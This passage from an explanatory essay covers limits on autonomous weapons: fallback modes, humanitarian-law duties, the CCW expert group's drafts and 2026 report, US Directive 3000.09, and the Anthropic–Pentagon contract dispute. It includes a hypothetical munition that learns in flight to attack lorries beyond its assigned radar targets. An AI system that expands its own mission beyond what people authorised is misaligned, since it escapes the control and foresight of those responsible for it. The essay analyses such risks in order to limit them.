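
When the systems that supply those measurements fail, Auto GCAS is supposed to stay passive, because with a wrong estimate of which way is up it might roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. This is sensible, but it removes the protection when a pilot in cloud may need it most. In December 2020 an F-16 pilot in Michigan had been dealing with lost satellite tracking shortly before flying into cloud, becoming disoriented and crashing, according to the Accident Investigation Board (2021). In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS disappeared off the island's east coast. Investigators for the Control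 Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, thought Auto GCAS could hardly have helped with a failed navigation system, 林 (2026) reports in *F-16年初失事 監委：自動防撞地系統難助於導航系統故障*.

The most important danger with a weapon is often that the target is a civilian, and no sensor measures civilian status. Whether a man in a pickup truck is a fighter depends on what he is doing and which group he belongs to. Two men can look identical to a camera even when an army may lawfully attack only one.

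If the monitor were a second AI that classifies people, it would have the same weakness it was supposed to guard against. It might still catch some errors, especially if it used a different sensor and different training data, but nobody could verify it the way they can verify a stopping distance.

It is often better to replace the condition that nobody can measure with a stricter one that is easier to check. For example, a radar-seeking munition could abort its attack if it detects any person within 50 metres of the antenna. It would still have to detect people, which is difficult in smoke or under a roof, but it would not have to identify them. The army would have to forgo some lawful attacks, since most people near a military radar are probably soldiers. This approach suits targets that are usually away from people, but it would rule out every attack on a person in a town.

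Limits on where, when and how many times a weapon can fire also avoid the need to judge who is a civilian, though they can't make any single attack lawful.

### Where each system can retreat to

A monitor is useful only if the backup puts the system in a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues note that cars and hovering aircraft can stop, while fixed-wing aircraft can circle.

| System | Usual fallback | When the fallback can kill |
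|---|---|---|
| Car | Brake and stop | In a fast lane, on a railway crossing or on top of a person |
| Hovering drone | Hover, then land | Above a crowd or a busy road |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle, then land | Near high ground, or when fuel runs out |
| Attacking munition | Break off, then deactivate or destroy itself | If it falls on people or leaves live explosive behind |
| Defensive weapon | Hold fire | When the incoming missile is real |

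A car's minimal risk condition is the simplest of these fallbacks. But the Cruise and Scottsdale crashes showed that even deciding whether to stay still requires some information about what is under the wheels.

Circling only gives an aircraft more time, because something still has to land it. Garmin sells a system for small aircraft that chooses an airport, flies there and lands without a pilot's help. In December 2025 it landed a plane near Denver after a loss of cabin pressure, its first use in a real emergency. This backup is far more complex than a 5g pull, so engineers have much more to verify.

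An attacking munition can fall back on not attacking, which is usually safe for the people below, while a car on a crowded freeway might have no fallback as safe. Britain's Brimstone missile, for example, can destroy itself if it finds no target in its assigned area. Deactivation must be reliable, because an unexploded warhead can kill somebody years later, and the law already requires deactivation mechanisms in some mines. A munition that loses track of its position over a town also has to come down somewhere. Its designers could have it climb and self-destruct in the air, but the fragments would still fall.

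Holding fire with a defensive weapon can leave people unprotected. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark, killing 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but the crew had left it on standby. In 2003, however, holding fire would have saved the Tornado's crew.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrong shot would kill two people and an unopposed missile would kill 30. Counting only deaths, firing is the better choice if the chance that the radar track really is a missile is above about 6% (2 / 32). Some alarms fall below even this low threshold. If the enemy has no anti-radiation missiles, a crew should hold fire on almost every alarm that reports one. During a heavy attack, a crew may be right to fire immediately on a ballistic missile alarm. The weapon's default should therefore vary with the type of alarm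 and the enemy's known weapons. Commanders can choose these defaults much more carefully before a battle than a crew can in the minute it may have during one.

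## Rules that limit what autonomous weapons may attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, also relies mostly on decisions that people make before an attack. Those who plan or order an attack must aim only at fighters and military objectives (distinction). They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and they must do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce the harm (precautions).

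These duties depend on what a person can foresee. A commander who attacks a depot with good reason to expect no civilians nearby does not break the proportionality rule merely because a family was there.

The effects of an attack are harder to foresee with an autonomous weapon, because its user must judge the attack without knowing its target or time. The crew of a Harpy has to consider every radar the munition might find during more than two and a half hours in the air. In that time, a family could take shelter beside a radar, or the radar's operators could surrender. Attackers must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but a crew that has lost contact with its weapon cannot find this out or recall the weapon.

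The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Whether an autonomous weapon is lawful can therefore depend on where and for how long a military uses it. The same munition might be lawful over an empty stretch of sea but unlawful over a port.

### A bus that carries soldiers for half an hour

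Under the Protocol, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying it must also bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank is military by nature. A bridge may become a military objective because of its location, a hotel because officers plan to move into it, and a bus because soldiers are riding in it.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying only civilians. Suppose a crew sees soldiers board such a bus and launches a munition programmed to find it. If the munition finds the bus an hour later, after the soldiers have got off and schoolchildren have got on, it can identify the bus correctly and still kill the children. Its sensors match the bus's shape and colour,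 which have not changed, but the bus was a lawful target only because it was carrying soldiers.

The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These seldom become civilian between launch and strike, and a sensor comes closer to detecting what makes them military. The restriction would not protect a family beside a radar. It would also fail if the information about a fixed site were out of date. Part of the base at Minab, for example, had become a school.

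An army that accepted the restriction would give up autonomous attacks on buses, bridges and occupied buildings. It could still attack them with weapons whose target a person chooses at the time, so it would lose fairly little, except where jamming prevents a person from guiding the weapon.

### The limits one by one

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

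A 2020 joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues), sorted possible controls into those on the weapon, those on the environment where an army uses it, and those that work through a human supervisor. UNIDIR (2022) reported that many people in the field accepted these as practical ways to limit autonomous weapons.

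The *Rolling text* (2025), from the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), has the most detailed official list of limits. It is a draft dated 18 December. The group had provisionally agreed on the wording, but no part would be final until the whole text was. Under the draft, the people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, and states should help ensure this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

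Limiting the types of target a weapon may attack helps prevent it from attacking kinds of objects its users never considered. For example, a munition that can home in only on radar signals will not attack a lorry just because it looks like a tank. But like any target profile, this limit depends on the weapon's own perception.

Limits on duration and area reduce the number of things a weapon can mistake for a target. If it searches a strip w kilometres wide at speed v for time t, and there are ρ civilian vehicles or vessels per square kilometre, it will pass about

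N = w · v · t · ρ

of them. If the chance of mistaking each one for a target is p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The table uses invented figures for a weapon that flies at 100 km/h and searches a strip one kilometre wide. Its makers measured p as 1 in 1,000, but in use it might be ten times worse.

| Search | Civilian vehicles or vessels passed | Chance of a mistake if p is 1 in 1,000 | Chance if p is 1 in 100 |
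|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours over farmland (5 per km²) | 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Twelve minutes over farmland | 100 | 10% | 63% |
| Two hours over a quiet stretch of sea (0.05 per km²) | 10 | 1% | 10% |

Cutting the flight from two hours to twelve minutes reduces mistaken attacks as much as making the recogniser ten times more accurate. It also helps when nobody knows the recogniser's error rate, as is usual after a distribution shift. Choosing an emptier area helps even more. The weapon needs only a clock and its position to obey these limits on time and area, though spoofing can falsify the position.

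A cap on the number of engagements limits the harm once a weapon starts making mistakes, especially when a shared fault makes many weapons err together, but it does not prevent the first wrong attack.

The December draft also provides that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Suppose a munition sent to destroy radars learns in flight that lorries often park beside them, and begins to attack lorries. Its crew assessed the likely harm from attacking radars, so their assessment no longer covers what the weapon is doing. Most of the other limits depend on this one, because a limit on search area, for example, does not constrain a weapon that can extend the area itself.

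Finally, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it should have a mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself. This guards against changes that nobody foresaw at launch, such as a ceasefire or a column of refugees on the road. An operator who learns of the refugees can recall the weapon, but only if the radio link works. A timer works even when the link is jammed, but it runs for the set time whether or not there are refugees.

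The draft sets no figures for these limits. A state that let a swarm carry out 1,000 engagements across a whole province for a month could claim to have limited the number, area and duration. The limits need to be tight enough for someone to anticipate the effects, and the draft leaves each state to judge whether they are.

### Should the law require predictability?

By July 2026 the group's draft report also included a requirement that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". Another paragraph prohibited using a weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. The ICRC urged states to keep both, saying they put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

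The argument for the requirement is that a commander can't judge an attack without some idea of how the weapon will behave. Tests on a desert range may be little help in predicting how it will behave over a city in fog. If the army can't predict that, the commander's estimate of civilian harm is close to a guess.

But predictability is an awkward legal standard. The word "adequately" specifies no error rate, and testing before a weapon enters use cannot establish how often very rare errors occur. Existing law mostly restricts a weapon's effects and sets no required level of predictability for its inner workings. Gunners cannot predict exactly where an unguided shell will land, but they know how widely their shells scatter and can judge the likely harm from that.

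The United States made a related objection to the term "human control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US argued that the term is new, that IHL doesn't require it, and that states understand it differently. It wanted the group to explain existing legal duties in detail and list specific measures for meeting them.

A weapon's effects can sometimes be predicted even when its functions cannot. In the quiet stretch of sea, a commander might be able to put a limit on the harm while knowing little about how the software recognises ships. In a town full of civilian vehicles, the commander would need good evidence of how often the software errs in such places. A rule about effects is therefore more fundamental, but an army could hardly comply with it in populated areas using a weapon whose functions it cannot predict.

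### Weapons that target people

The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The prohibition would still allow an autonomous attack on a crewed tank, because the weapon's target profile would represent the tank.

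The ICRC's main reason is that such weapons would carry a significant risk of violations in almost any realistic battle it can imagine. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is protected from attack at once, so his status can change even faster than the bus's. Wounded soldiers are also protected, but a camera may not be able to tell a man lying in wait from a man who is dying. The ICRC adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire these weapons.

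An army may lawfully shell a trench full of soldiers, even though a shell cannot spare anyone who surrenders, and a drone that recognised raised hands might kill fewer people who are out of the fight. But when an army shells a trench, an officer has decided to attack that trench at that time. The drone would assess each person it found, perhaps an hour later and in another place.

The objection is strongest for an attack that lasts a few minutes in an area without civilians. A state could try to write an exception for such cases, but exempting one army's planned attacks would do little to keep the weapons from spreading. An armed group that captured some would not be bound by the army's instructions about where to use them.

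### What the September report kept and lost

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes its working definition, which covers weapons and technology that together can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator stepping in.

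Hours before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded the group's understanding that this definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition covers a weapon if people give it a class of targets and it determines which objects in that class to attack. A Harpy hunting for radars would qualify. An attack on a particular enemy formation is different, because the people planning it have picked the group of targets themselves.

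Sari thinks the wording leaves important questions open. Armies increasingly connect sensors, software and weapons in networks, where the parts that contribute to an attack may change from moment to moment. Read literally, the definition might include a distant sensor just because it could feed data to an autonomous weapon. But it seems to leave out systems such as Lavender and Maven when people approve each target, however briefly.

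At a preparatory meeting the following week, several governments described what had been dropped from the report, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table compares their accounts with the earlier drafts.

| Provision | In earlier drafts | In the adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | In the July 2026 draft | Removed, according to Brazil, Norway and Ireland |
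| Ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | In the December 2025 and July 2026 drafts | Not retained, according to Brazil and the ICRC |
| Restriction to objectives that are military by nature | In December, as "military objects" | Already gone by July |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | In December | Missing, according to France and Norway |
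| Legal review after a weapon is modified | In December | Missing, according to France and Ireland |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | In neither the December nor the July draft | Not included |
| Control and human judgement | In December and July | Kept, with some measures to support them |
| Human responsibility, which nobody can transfer to a machine | In December | Kept |

Some of these changes came very late. Austria said a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. On the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey was still stating for the record how it understood a paragraph that apparently limited changes to mission parameters.

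It is less clear what happened to the limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. No government at the meeting listed them among the losses, but Norway said the report included only some of the measures for keeping human control. The ICRC complained that it mostly restated general rules, when the people who develop and use these weapons need specific guidance. Limits of this kind have had consensus before. The group's 2023 report recommended limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

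Indiscriminate weapons remain unlawful despite the deletions, because the report is not binding and existing law still applies. But states lost an agreed explanation of how that law applies to a machine that selects its own targets. Governments may also interpret even the firmest remaining wording differently. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated that "must" in the report refers only to obligations each state already has.

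Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report understates the progress made over three years but is still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Whether to write a treaty

Russia argues that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for additional prohibitions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war, and wants each state to decide how to keep them under human control.

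The United States prefers voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). At the September meeting, the US delegation said the group had needed more time on how existing rules apply and on when states should review a modified weapon. It proposed subgroups for specific legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their practices. More detail on how the rules apply would help, since a commander can do little with a general duty to be careful. But voluntary exchanges would not oblige any state to adopt another's practices.

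Singapore argued, more practically, against moving quickly because a treaty would hardly be effective if the states that build and use most autonomous weapons stayed outside it. India also wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technologies.

Supporters of a treaty think existing law leaves too much to each government's interpretation. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches", which could undermine the law. A treaty could make the limits on area, time and targets shared obligations, so an army that observed them would have less reason to fear that others did not. Supporters also point out that the technology is advancing while the talks continue.

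Past treaties give some support to both sides. When the CCW could not agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines, a group of states negotiated one elsewhere and signed it in 1997. States did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Many countries destroyed their stocks, though the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025, five European states that border Russia moved to leave the mine ban because they feared an attack. A treaty can evidently change what its members do even if the great powers don't join, but members may leave when they feel threatened.

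By early September, more than 70 states supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher count, but JURIST describes those 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

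The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, did not authorise treaty negotiations, which required consensus rather than a majority. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and postponed the decision on whether that instrument will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) described the outcome as a minimal consensus.

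The new task goes further than the group's old one, which was only to formulate "elements" of an instrument. But any party can still block a binding text in 2028, and in the meantime armies can use autonomous weapons under whatever limits they set themselves.

### The Pentagon's own limits

Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense has limited what autonomous weapons may attack. The version of 25 January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack.

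Under the directive, an autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator, along with other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment the directive reserves for the operator.

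A driverless car that leaves its operational design domain must similarly either hand over control or stop. A munition can easily detect that its time limit has passed, but not that civilians have entered its area. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the munition can only break off the attack.

Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They consider, among other things, whether the design allows for human judgement and whether tests show that the weapon works in realistic conditions. The directive also calls for new tests after changes to the system, including its software, since an update can make earlier test results obsolete.

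Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including human-supervised weapons that defend a base or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as the Patriot and the Phalanx do. This exemption is understandable because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But the Patriot killed the wrong people by mistake in 2003, even though it had human supervisors. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

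The directive is more specific than the Geneva report in requiring a weapon to stop or seek human input when it cannot stay within its limits. But it is one department's policy, which the department can change without asking Congress or other countries. It also sets no maximum time, area or number of engagements.

### Limits in a supplier's contract

Companies that supply AI to armies can set limits too. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) found that the Geneva report places few direct obligations on companies that develop autonomous capabilities. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 tested how much a company could achieve through its contract.

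In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the two exceptions.

Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in a statement on 26 February 2026 that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put American soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. Pentagon officials replied that the law and the department's policies already covered these concerns. They also argued that a private company should not be able to veto military decisions, perhaps in the middle of an operation.

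On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington left a related designation under a different law in place while it considered the company's challenge.

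OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the talks with Anthropic broke down. The wording it published permits all lawful uses, except that its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 allows some weapons to attack without a person's approval, this exception restricts less than Anthropic's did. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons. That is a technical barrier to some uses, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a data centre.

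Both sides had a reasonable concern. An elected government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. But the supplier may know better than the buyer where its product fails, and makers of engines and medicines also state when people should not use their products. The Pentagon can buy elsewhere if it dislikes the conditions, but the argument about who should control military decisions does not by itself justify punishing the company for insisting on them.

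A contract is a weak limit on what an army does because it binds only one customer's use of one supplier's product, and the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. The supplier may also see little of what happens on classified networks. Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons left a large part of the mandate untouched, because it did not apply as long as people approved the targets, however many there were. The United States attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the president's order, reportedly with Claude still in use inside Maven.

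### Checking whether armies comply

Treaties, directives and contracts show what governments and companies have agreed to, and successive drafts can show what some of them would not accept, but these documents are poor evidence of what happens in a war. The duty to verify a target was already law when the missiles hit the school at Minab. The UN mission found that the United States had failed in that duty, but it had to work without the targeting records.

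Software limits are especially hard to verify. An inspector can see that a munition has one warhead and fuel for half an hour, but not whether its software would keep it inside a boundary or let it change targets on its own. An army could also pass an inspection and install different software the next day.

If a weapon stored the limits its crew had set, its position, and the sensor data that led it to attack, investigators could compare each attack with the weapon's mandate. An army could still withhold or alter these records, and a munition that destroys itself would have to transmit them first. A traceability requirement would have given states a reason to solve these problems, but it was one of the provisions removed in Geneva.
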